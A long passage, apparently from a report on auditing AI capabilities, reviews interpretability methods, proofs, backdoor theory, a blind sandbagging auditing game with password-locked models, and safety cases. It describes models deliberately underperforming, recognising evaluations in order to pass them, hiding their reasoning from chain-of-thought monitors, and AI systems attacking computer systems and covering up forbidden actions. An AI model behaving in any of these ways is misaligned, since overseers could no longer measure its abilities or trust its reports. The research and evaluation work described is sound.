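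Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. Harmless parts could combine into a dangerous capability, which is as much a problem for neurons as for SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact such as a crucial laboratory temperature may therefore have no single neuron that auditors could find or rule out.

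Clean units would not eliminate interference weights either. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that components communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are components, so the connections between them overlap even if every component has a perfect description. They trained a single-layer language model to study the problem.

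A list of MLP neurons also leaves out attention. If a user pastes a scientific paper into the laboratory planner's prompt and the planner copies a temperature from it into step 12 of its plan, attention has to carry that number across thousands of words. Someone with a complete list of neuron labels might learn that the planner represents temperatures and steps, but not that it can put this temperature in this step. Attention heads could be listed instead, but a single computation is often spread over several heads.

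The measurements also depend on the choice of text. A model whose average loss rises 2.9 percent, say from 2.00 to about 2.06, could have completely lost a skill that ordinary text almost never requires. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers took up this work partly because models do unexpected and sometimes harmful things in situations outside their training data. Evidence that neurons are sparse on typical text doesn't show what those neurons do in such situations.

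Neurons are better suited to showing that something is present than that it is absent, and finding it once is enough to refute a claim of absence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that were meant to have unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. The neurons helped show that most of the unlearning methods had apparently hidden the knowledge, often behind something like a backdoor, rather than removing it.

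### Splitting the weights into parts

Weight decomposition takes attention and MLPs together. It divides the trained weights themselves into parts, each of which should carry out one small piece of the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as

W = s₁r₁ᵀ + s₂r₂ᵀ + … + s_C r_Cᵀ + Δ.

Given activations h, part i measures how far h points along the direction rᵢ and scales sᵢ by that amount, so it contributes (rᵢ·h)sᵢ. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

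The parts sum exactly to the original weights only because of Δ, which the researchers define as whatever the other parts leave out. They train the method to keep Δ small and to make it unnecessary. Some related methods don't aim for such a sum. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes one that reconstructs gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights.

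Many sets of parts could add up to the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose a useful one. A second network predicts how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours decompositions in which few parts are important at a time and removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, has little effect on the model's output.

Removing the unimportant parts in any combination must leave the output unchanged. This rules out a set of parts that is only a lookup table, with a separate part for every training example that is used only on that example. Such a set would reproduce the original output perfectly but explain nothing about how the model works. It would fail the stricter test because adding back some of the supposedly unimportant parts would change the output. The test also detects two parts that cancel each other. Removing both changes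 nothing, but removing either one alone does, so both count as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They found 9,972 parts in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each position in the text. Many of the parts had clear roles, including some in attention layers that worked across several heads. The researchers also edited one part by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

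The table shows how well the parts without Δ reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the parts.

| Parts used | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| All important parts, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
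| Only parts with some importance for the token | 2.94 | 12% |

The full set of parts performs nearly as well as the original model, but an auditor who reads only the 205 or so important parts at each position is reading a noticeably worse model. For comparison, Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered about 10 percent of GPT-4's training computation while replacing only one layer, although the two models were trained with different efficiency, which makes the figures hard to compare.

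The method could still miss a rare capability. Bushnaq and colleagues count a part as in use if its average importance exceeds one in a million. A part that is essential on one token in ten million and irrelevant on all others would fall below that threshold. A skill that the decomposition's training text never calls for could also end up in Δ, since the method only checks that Δ is unnecessary on that text. For example, a password-locked skill could end up there if the text lacks the password.

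The labels "important" and "unimportant" also fail under adversarial testing. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to choose which unimportant parts to remove, and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts changes the predictions drastically. The researchers don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every such attack, because an optimiser can exploit random noise in circuits that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

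Another limitation is the model's small size. The decomposition also omitted the matrices that translate between tokens and activations, which contain more than half of the model's 67 million weights. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026) reports that the method had recently reached 28 million weights, excluding those matrices. Some open models now have about three trillion weights, roughly 100,000 times as many. The July paper's approach requires less computation because it recovers only the parts that a model uses on a chosen set of examples. This could help auditors investigate a particular danger, but they would have to choose the danger first, as with specialised SAEs, and could no longer claim to have accounted for the whole network.

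### A short proof on a toy task

A proof can cover inputs nobody has tried, and its conclusion holds whether or not anyone has named the network's features. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross and colleagues (2024), is the starting point for proofs based on interpretability. They trained small networks, with one layer of attention and no MLP, to output the largest number in a short sequence, then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

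Suppose the sequence has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer. With ten numbers, there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences.

Understanding the network makes a shorter proof possible. A network can solve this task by attending mostly to the largest number and copying what it attends to. If a network works this way, the proof doesn't need to check every sequence. It can check the 64³, or 262,144, combinations of the largest number, the last number and one competitor. For each combination, it calculates how much attention the competitor could draw away from the largest number, then assumes that all the other positions contain equally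 harmful competitors. If the network still gives the right answer, it must do so on every sequence that fits that combination.

The shorter proof gives a looser bound, because most sequences don't contain the worst competitor in every position. In a hypothetical case, the network might be right on 99.9 percent of sequences while the proof establishes only 95 percent. Researchers can shorten the proof again by replacing a table of weights with a simple rule and a limit on the rule's error, but this loosens the bound further. At the extreme, a proof with no calculation establishes only that the accuracy is at least zero.

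A better explanation improves this trade-off. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure as a verifier, a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A wrong explanation makes the bound weak but not false. This is an advantage over a dictionary of latents, where a wrong label can lead an auditor to a false conclusion. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds, so researchers can use the bounds to grade explanations.

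### Why the bound weakens

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. Once the explanation has accounted for the regular part of the weights, small irregular differences remain that nobody can describe briefly. A proof must allow for their effects all adding up in the wrong direction.

Suppose there are 100 such differences, and each can shift the score of the right answer by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their directions are random, they will usually shift the total by about 1 or less. In the worst case, they shift it by 10. If the right answer normally leads by 3, the network will almost always be correct, but the proof can't establish this. Checking every combination of differences individually would make the proof long again.

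The problem gets worse with depth, because later layers can amplify earlier errors. If each layer could double the error, 60 layers would multiply the limit on the error by about 10¹⁸, even if the actual error stayed tiny. The SAE residual would cause the same problem in a proof based on a dictionary. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. That would give up the guarantee and offer little reassurance against an attacker looking for unusual cases.

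Compact proofs have so far been published only for models much smaller and simpler than commercial language models. Gross and colleagues left MLPs and the normalisation steps found in most language models to future work, and follow-up studies have proved bounds for small networks trained on mathematical tasks such as group operations. Other verification tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but they prove much narrower properties. They might prove, for example, that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will alter its label, which guarantees nothing about other pictures.

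### Stating what to prove

Even with longer and cleverer proofs, a more basic difficulty would remain: "cannot help make a weapon" has no exact definition, unlike "output the largest number", for which a computer can check every answer. Whether a laboratory plan helps depends on the reader's skill, equipment and other sources of information, and on whether the procedure works in a real laboratory.

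A developer could prove a simpler statement, such as that the model never outputs any of 500 listed phrases. But a filter could guarantee that without any proof about the network, and a user could still get the same content by asking for a paraphrase or another language. The developer could instead train a classifier to recognise dangerous plans and prove that every output of the model receives a low score. This proof would not rule out dangerous plans that the classifier misses, such as plans written as short stories.

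A claim about every possible input must also cover inputs that already contain a dangerous procedure. Any useful model can summarise a document or put its steps in order, so the claim would probably be false for every such model. A workable claim would have to be about help beyond what the user supplied, which is even harder to define formally.

Finally, a proof applies to one set of weights. A claim that nobody can bring out a capability for $100,000 also covers fine-tuned versions of the model, so a proof supporting it would have to cover all the weights an attacker could reach within that budget. A proof about the laboratory planner's current weights would no longer apply after the first step of fine-tuning. It could still be useful if the developer keeps the weights secure and runs the model only on its own servers, because people would then be using the model the proof covers.

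### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Some researchers aim for a good estimate instead of a proof. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a small model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next, given random inputs from a precisely defined distribution. They studied probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples.

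One approach, importance sampling, looks for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects for having favoured them. Let p(x) be the normal probability of input x, and q(x) its probability under the new sampling scheme. The estimate is

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the sampled inputs that produce the output.

Suppose a model produces the output only when its input contains a certain phrase, which normally happens once in 100 million inputs. If the researchers include the phrase in half of their samples, half of the samples produce the output. Each of these gets a weight of 2 in 100 million, so the estimate is one in 100 million, which is correct. But if the search never finds the phrase, the estimate is zero, and the method fails in the same way as ordinary testing.

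The other approach estimates the probability of the output without finding any such input. Researchers record activations on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how much of it lies in the region that would produce the output. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If a score follows a normal distribution and the output requires a value five standard deviations above the mean, the probability is about one in 3.5 million. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation has heavier tails, and the probability rises to about one in 1,500. Small samples from the two distributions can look much alike.

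In Wu and Hilton's tests, both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. The results suggest that auditors could one day estimate failure rates far too low for direct testing to measure. But the models had at most four layers, and the target was a single token. A working laboratory plan can take thousands of forms, so auditors would again need a formal test for whether an output is dangerous. They would also need a realistic distribution of inputs that accounts for attackers, who don't choose prompts at random.

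### Behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden

Any inspection also has limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. For some types of model, this holds even if the inspectors have all the weights.

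The theorem concerns a trainer who sets out to deceive. It leaves open whether auditors could find every dangerous capability in a model that a developer trained in good faith, but it rules out a procedure that can certify, for any weights from any source, that nothing is hidden in them. A regulator that doesn't trust a model's developer would therefore need evidence about how the developer trained it, such as records of the data and code that an outsider can check, or the ability to repeat part of the training.

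## How internal and behavioural methods compare on the same models

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem concerns behaviour hidden as well as cryptography allows. Finding out how well auditors detect less well-hidden behaviour takes an experiment. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the same investigators used behavioural tests, internal measurements and fine-tuning on the same models.

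### Five models and a blind team

A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked, so they scored lower on some tests than they could. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the models were trained. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, hard science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe.

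The rules ensured that each model was clearly either sandbagging or benign. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. A benign model could score at most 5 points below the model it came from. The blue team could compare the five models with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model they knew to be benign, but not with the models the red team had started from.

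In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table gives their overall confidence, in percent, that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if it was 90 or more for a sandbagging model, or 50 or less for a benign one.

| Model | Sandbagging? | After phase one | After phase two |
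|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking puzzles only | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | No | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | No | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | No | 95 | 95 |

The blue team got one model right in phase one and two in phase two. After the first phase they wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their one correct verdict in that phase, on Oak, was partly luck, because they were 92 percent confident that it was sandbagging on general reasoning, where it wasn't, and 75 percent confident about the hacking puzzles, where it was. In phase two they correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging but got Oak wrong, and their verdict on Maple counted as correct only because 49 is just below the limit.

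Five models are too few to show that these scores are worse than guessing. Tossing a coin for each model would give one or no correct answers 19 percent of the time, and two or fewer half the time. The confidence figures are also a poor guide to what the blue team believed. To win, the team had to report at least 90 percent confidence on every sandbagging model, and Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated its confidence.

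The difficulty of the models greatly affected the results. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team had only 40 person-hours but caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign models.

### What each method found

In the main game, the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, but they did find suspicious behaviour in models that were not underperforming on purpose. An automated agent noticed that Baobab had answered 49.9 percent of the science questions correctly and suggested that the model had aimed for half. The blue team also thought it odd that Yew repeated failed commands, although Yew was in effect a copy of the trusted reference model. They had expected the five models to be more capable than the reference, so ordinary weakness looked deliberate.

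Prompting did little better. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusually large gains. Benign models often gained as much as sandbagging ones, and Cedar gained less than Yew. The team couldn't use the reference model to estimate a normal gain, because each benign model responded to different prompts. An 8-point gain on the hacking puzzles correctly pointed to Oak, but many other signals were false.

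The probes were the most informative method of the first phase. To train them, the blue team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, had it process true and false statements, and fitted a linear classifier to the difference in its activations. Across many tests, Cedar's deception scores were higher than in ordinary conversation and higher than the reference model's. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when they supplied the password. The difference remained when they compared only questions Cedar had answered correctly, or only those it had got wrong, so the probes were responding to more than wrong answers.

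The probes also raised false alarms. Baobab and Oak overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and the probes gave high scores to both habits. The blue team noticed this but had no clean way to remove the effect from the scores. Maple looked suspicious because the team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set. The probes failed altogether on Oak. The blue team discovered this during the game when they told Oak to underperform and its deception score didn't rise, so they set those probes aside.

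The blue team would have made better predictions if it had trusted the probes more, but it couldn't tell whether the probes had detected deception or something that accompanied deception in the training examples. This is a practical problem for auditors, because a probe reading that nobody can validate won't persuade a regulator, even if it is correct.

### Training on one demonstration

In phase two the blue team fine-tuned every model except Yew on a single transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem from the test. They measured the score after each pass over the transcript and kept the best. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been sandbagging, which is how the team caught it.

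There was not enough time during the game to train Yew, or to train any model on the hacking puzzles. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on the puzzles afterwards, its score rose by 35 points. They think this would have been enough to show that Oak was holding back, and that training Yew would have shown that Yew was not. However, Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the 35-point gain would have exaggerated how much Oak was holding back.

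Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. Keeping the best score from several passes probably contributed to these gains. If a model's true accuracy is 50 percent and each measurement uses 100 questions, chance typically shifts the result by about 5 points. The best of ten independent measurements would then be nearly 8 points too high on average. The actual inflation was probably smaller because successive passes over the same transcript resemble each other. Evaluators can avoid this inflation by choosing the pass on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

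Most models reached nearly 100 percent at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always made the same replies. Training on the demonstration taught them winning moves that they could repeat.

The blue team also tried training on one test and measuring performance on another. Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking puzzles after training on a science question, but the method did not work for Oak, which was holding back only on the hacking puzzles. Demonstrations of harmless procedures might therefore not bring out an ability that the laboratory planner hides only on dangerous ones. Teaching the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either sandbagging model, and it lowered most scores.

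Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. This helps evaluators judge a claim that a capability is absent, because they can report a higher score without deciding why the original one was lower. Baobab's 10-point gain, for example, was a false alarm in a game about sandbagging, but it was useful as a measurement of capability because it suggested that the original score was too low. Detection still matters for other decisions, because deliberate underperformance is a much more serious problem for a developer than a low test score.

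One demonstration recovered full performance in both sandbagging models. With only two successes in two attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Failures do occur, as when fine-tuning did not break the circuit-broken lock that Le and colleagues built.

### Sparse autoencoders after the game

The blue team didn't use SAEs during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues examined Cedar and Oak with public SAEs that Goodfire had trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model the red team had used to make both.

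Some of Cedar's most active latents had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. In the original Llama model, more of the top latents had labels about the tasks, such as step-by-step mathematical reasoning. Another latent, labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was more active in Cedar without its password on the tests than in ordinary conversation. The increase was larger than in the original model or in Cedar with its password.

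A blind team might not have noticed that latent. It wasn't among Cedar's most active ones, its strength tracked the amount of sandbagging only weakly, and the comparison that made it stand out used models the blue team wasn't allowed to see. Relying on latents could also have led to a false accusation. On the same tests, the most active latent in the original Llama model was about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything and nobody had trained it to underperform. The researchers remained divided over how much SAEs would have helped.

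The paper gives several reasons for caution. The two games involved ten models and one blue team, too few to calculate reliable error rates. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own, but they may also be harder to catch by reading their output, since they don't have to reason about when to hold back. The people who produced the SAE results already knew which models were sandbagging.

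### Finding a hidden objective

Internal tools have done better when auditors had something to find. The sandbagging game was inspired by a blind game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Their red team trained a hidden objective into a model, and investigators had to work out what it was. Taylor and colleagues cite that audit as one of the studies where SAEs helped to reveal undesirable traits.

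Marks and colleagues' investigators had to explain a model that did have a hidden objective. The blue team in the sandbagging game also had to clear innocent models, which the red team was allowed to design to attract suspicion. An investigator looking for an objective can follow many bad leads and still succeed, because a good lead can be checked. If an active latent suggests that a model is trying to please a particular reader, the investigator can test this by writing new prompts that should trigger the behaviour. No such check exists for the conclusion that a model is hiding nothing.

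A tool can be excellent for finding problems and still nearly useless for showing that there are none. Suppose a tool flags half of the models that have a certain hidden trait and 1 percent of those that don't. A flag multiplies the odds of the trait by 50, but the absence of a flag only about halves them (0.5/0.99). If models without the trait attract flags as easily as Baobab did, the tool loses its value for finding problems too. At a false-alarm rate of 40 percent, a flag would multiply the odds by only 1.25.

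Two studies from 2026 add to the record of successful searches. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the SAE's list of latents with ordinary sentences. One copy of the language model learns to turn an activation h into a written description, and a second copy learns to turn the description back into an activation ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make ĥ close to h. In an automated test where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

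The descriptions are easy to read, but the training does not directly reward accuracy. Two networks could in principle converge on wording that restores the activation but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, and an auditor would have to do the same.

In the second study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours such as backdoors. The blue team in the sandbagging game had no earlier version to compare with, but a developer auditing its own model usually has one. An outside auditor who wants this evidence should ask for the earlier weights. The comparison is less helpful for a capability the model acquired in its original training, because both versions will have it.

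### SAE probes against ordinary probes

When auditors can name what they are looking for, they can train a probe on the activations directly or on the latents of an SAE. An ordinary probe computes a score w·h + b from the activations h and may use any direction in them, while an SAE probe is restricted to a few latents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected this restriction to make SAE probes hold up better on new kinds of text. For example, if every dangerous request in the training examples happened to be in capital letters, an ordinary probe might learn to detect capitals without anyone noticing. If the probe were instead built from five labelled latents, a researcher could see that one of them was "capital letters" and remove it.

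*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAE probes did not, on the whole, generalise better to unfamiliar data, as had been predicted they would. Results for removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. The probes may have done no better because the SAE's dictionary had lost or scattered the information they needed, as happens with missing and absorbed concepts.

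Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged their progress mainly by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. They now consider this a tactical mistake. Zero error would have been wonderful, but they could not say what a smaller, non-zero error would make possible. They learned far more from tasks with a measurable result, such as the probe comparison. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things researchers did not expect.

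In an audit, SAEs are therefore useful mainly for finding candidates nobody had thought of, which an auditor could then examine with a probe, an edit or a new test.

### Editing out the recognition of tests

Internal methods can also improve a behavioural test. When Anthropic prepared to release Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0 percent. Nanda and colleagues report that the rate fell because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

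Anthropic's interpretability researchers then edited the model while it took the tests. They found a direction v in its activations associated with recognising an evaluation and subtracted some amount α of it:

h → h − αv

With the edit, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The subtraction only partly removed the recognition, so the rate without any recognition could have been higher. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) uses the case as an example of a simple method beating more complex ones.

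The size of the change is worrying for anyone who relies on clean test results. A model that misbehaves in 8 percent of runs would show no misbehaviour in 50 runs only 1.5 percent of the time, so an evaluator who saw none would feel safe in ruling that rate out. But this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere, and an edit like Anthropic's is one of the few ways to check that.

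The same approach could strengthen a capability test. Suppose, using invented figures, that the laboratory planner recognises 90 percent of its problems as tests and deliberately fails those. If it fails all 299 trials, its success rate on the problems it doesn't recognise could still be as high as about 10 percent. If an edit reduces recognition to 30 percent and the planner fails another 299 trials, that upper limit falls to about 1.4 percent. The calculation needs a trustworthy measure of how often the model recognises a test, and counting its own remarks about being tested doesn't provide one.

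Such a measure might come from the activations. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. An evaluator could use a tool that reads activations both before and after the edit. However, a tool that reads the same direction the edit removes would automatically indicate success, so the check should use a different method or layer.

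An edit needs much the same controls as a test on an SAE's reconstruction. One control tests the edited model on ordinary procedures to show that the planner still works, and another replaces the edit with a random vector of the same length. The random vector matters even more in tests of behaviour, because a disturbed model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to recognising tests.

Evaluators would learn more from a rise in the score than from continued failure. If the planner writes a working plan after the edit, it already had the ability, since a single fixed vector can't contain the details of a long procedure. If it still fails, the evaluators have ruled out only that it was holding back because it recognised a test, and only to the extent that the edit worked. A model might also hold back because of the subject of a question, even when it doesn't think it is being tested. Oak held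 back only on hacking puzzles presented in a particular way, so removing its recognition of tests might have made no difference.

### Less to read in the model's reasoning

Behavioural evidence includes both a model's final answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning that most leading models write out before answering. Evaluators read this reasoning for signs that a model is holding back. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called such monitoring a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how training decisions would affect it.

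By the end of 2026 the opportunity was shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system when it does something undesirable. AISI tracked the properties that make this possible in the models it tested before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

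One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the institute's figures for competition mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier solved only problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These models were explicitly instructed to omit the content, and according to 凤凰网科技, the report has no figures on how often such omissions happen in ordinary use.

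Developers have seen similar changes. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

These results bear on the sandbagging game's assumption that a model can underperform without reasoning about it in writing. The game's models did so because the red team had trained them to directly. In 2025 Taylor, Black and colleagues thought the assumption was probably too pessimistic for the systems of the time, which might have had to work out in writing when and how to underperform. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out its reasoning may not need to. The institute's figures cover contest problems and don't show that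 any model can plan to deceive an evaluator this way, but an evaluator can now infer less from finding no suspicious reasoning in a transcript.

Activations become more valuable as a model's text becomes less informative, because a model that reasons without writing out its steps still has to compute the answer internally. This doesn't make any internal method more accurate. For example, a probe that gives false alarms on double negatives will still give them when the model writes less.

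### How much reliability to expect

Researchers disagree about how much internal methods can eventually achieve. The best-known optimistic case is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, presents interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The usual argument for this view is that a deceptive model can produce whatever outputs its evaluators want to see, but its internal computation would be much harder to fake.

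Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to share this view but argued against it in 2025. He thinks its supporters are right about the weaknesses of behavioural tests but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability. Current tools miss things and leave errors. Researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing to check their explanations against. A model may also combine tidy mechanisms with a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, come from the tidy mechanisms, but says he can't be sure.

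The difficulty most relevant to certification is proving a negative. An auditor who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed one, and Nanda doesn't know whether ruling that out would require understanding 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent. He is more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment where it exists, though finding none would be weak evidence that the model is aligned.

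He concludes that neither approach will give high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people, and suggests that "high" might mean roughly a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. This leaves open whether either approach can support a judgement about today's laboratory planner. He still wants interpretability among the safeguards, because a method that is no more accurate than a behavioural test is useful if it makes different mistakes. He also allows that he could be surprised if large numbers of advanced AI systems take over the research. This exception matters more now that AI does a growing share of the work at leading laboratories.

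By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving particular safety problems with whatever method works, as they explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Each project needs a proxy task, an objective test on which success would convince the team that it had made progress towards the real goal. The edit to Sonnet 4.5 is their leading example. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seems to them far out of reach, though they don't claim that research on it is useless and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time.

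Readers of the post disagreed about whether this was wise or amounted to giving up. One wrote that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to plan for, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their work would be useful. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps. Another reader, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years.

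Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey describes the team's historical aim as fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how they interact, and enumerative safety would need something close to that. Over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models do at different levels of detail.

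Lindsey gives declining monitorability as one reason. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, developers need monitors that read activations. Another reason is a run of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its circumstances had led to the decision. Such an investigation begins with an event that everyone agrees took place, so the auditors know there is a cause to find. Someone judging whether the laboratory planner lacks a capability has no such event to start from.

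## Putting the evidence into one claim

Evidence about the laboratory planner may include failed trials, elicitation records, probe scores and a search of a feature dictionary, each with its own error rate. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI from older practice in six British industries.

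Under their proposal, a developer first describes the whole system and where it will run. The developer then replaces the vague promise that nothing terrible will happen with specific outcomes to rule out, such as terrorists using the model to develop a biological weapon. The developer must also justify any assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders can't steal the weights. Finally, the developer argues that the parts of the system, alone or together, are unlikely to produce those outcomes.

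Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, illustrated by reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or a credible person might vouch that the diamond is secure (deference). A claim that a model lacks a capability belongs in an inability argument, which has to hold even if nothing restrains the model or its users. If the planner is safe only because a filter blocks bad requests, the developer is making a control argument and has to defend the filter.

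### Six premises and how to attack them

The standard inability argument in *Safety Cases* has six premises. The table pairs each with an objection that a critic of the laboratory planner could try to establish.

| What the developer must show | How a critic could attack it |
|---|---|
| A red team has identified how people could cause the harm with an unrestricted model | Describe a workable route that the red team missed |
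| A model that fails certain harmless proxy tasks can't carry out those strategies | Find a model that fails the proxy tasks but plans the real procedure |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them | Get a working plan by using better demonstrations |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability | Build a locked copy that the same fine-tuning doesn't unlock |
| The model will remain unable for as long as it is in use | Give it a new tool, more training or a textbook |
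| The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people it worries about | Show that an attacker would have more time, money or expertise |

A critic needs to refute only one premise. If the premises are independent, a reviewer who is 95 percent sure of each should be about 74 percent sure of all six. The planner might still be harmless if a premise failed, but the case would no longer establish that it is.

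In 2024 Clymer and colleagues described the fourth premise as poorly understood. Fine-tuning can fail because the model would do the task differently from the demonstrations, the optimisation goes wrong, or there are too few examples. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. In later experiments, fine-tuning worked on the eleven ordinary locks that Le and colleagues tested but not on the one reinforced by circuit breaking.

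The second premise depends on the choice of proxy. *Safety Cases* gives the example of scoring above 50 percent on a set of questions about developing biological weapons. A model that exceeds that threshold isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developer can no longer use this argument and needs a harder proxy or a different kind of argument.

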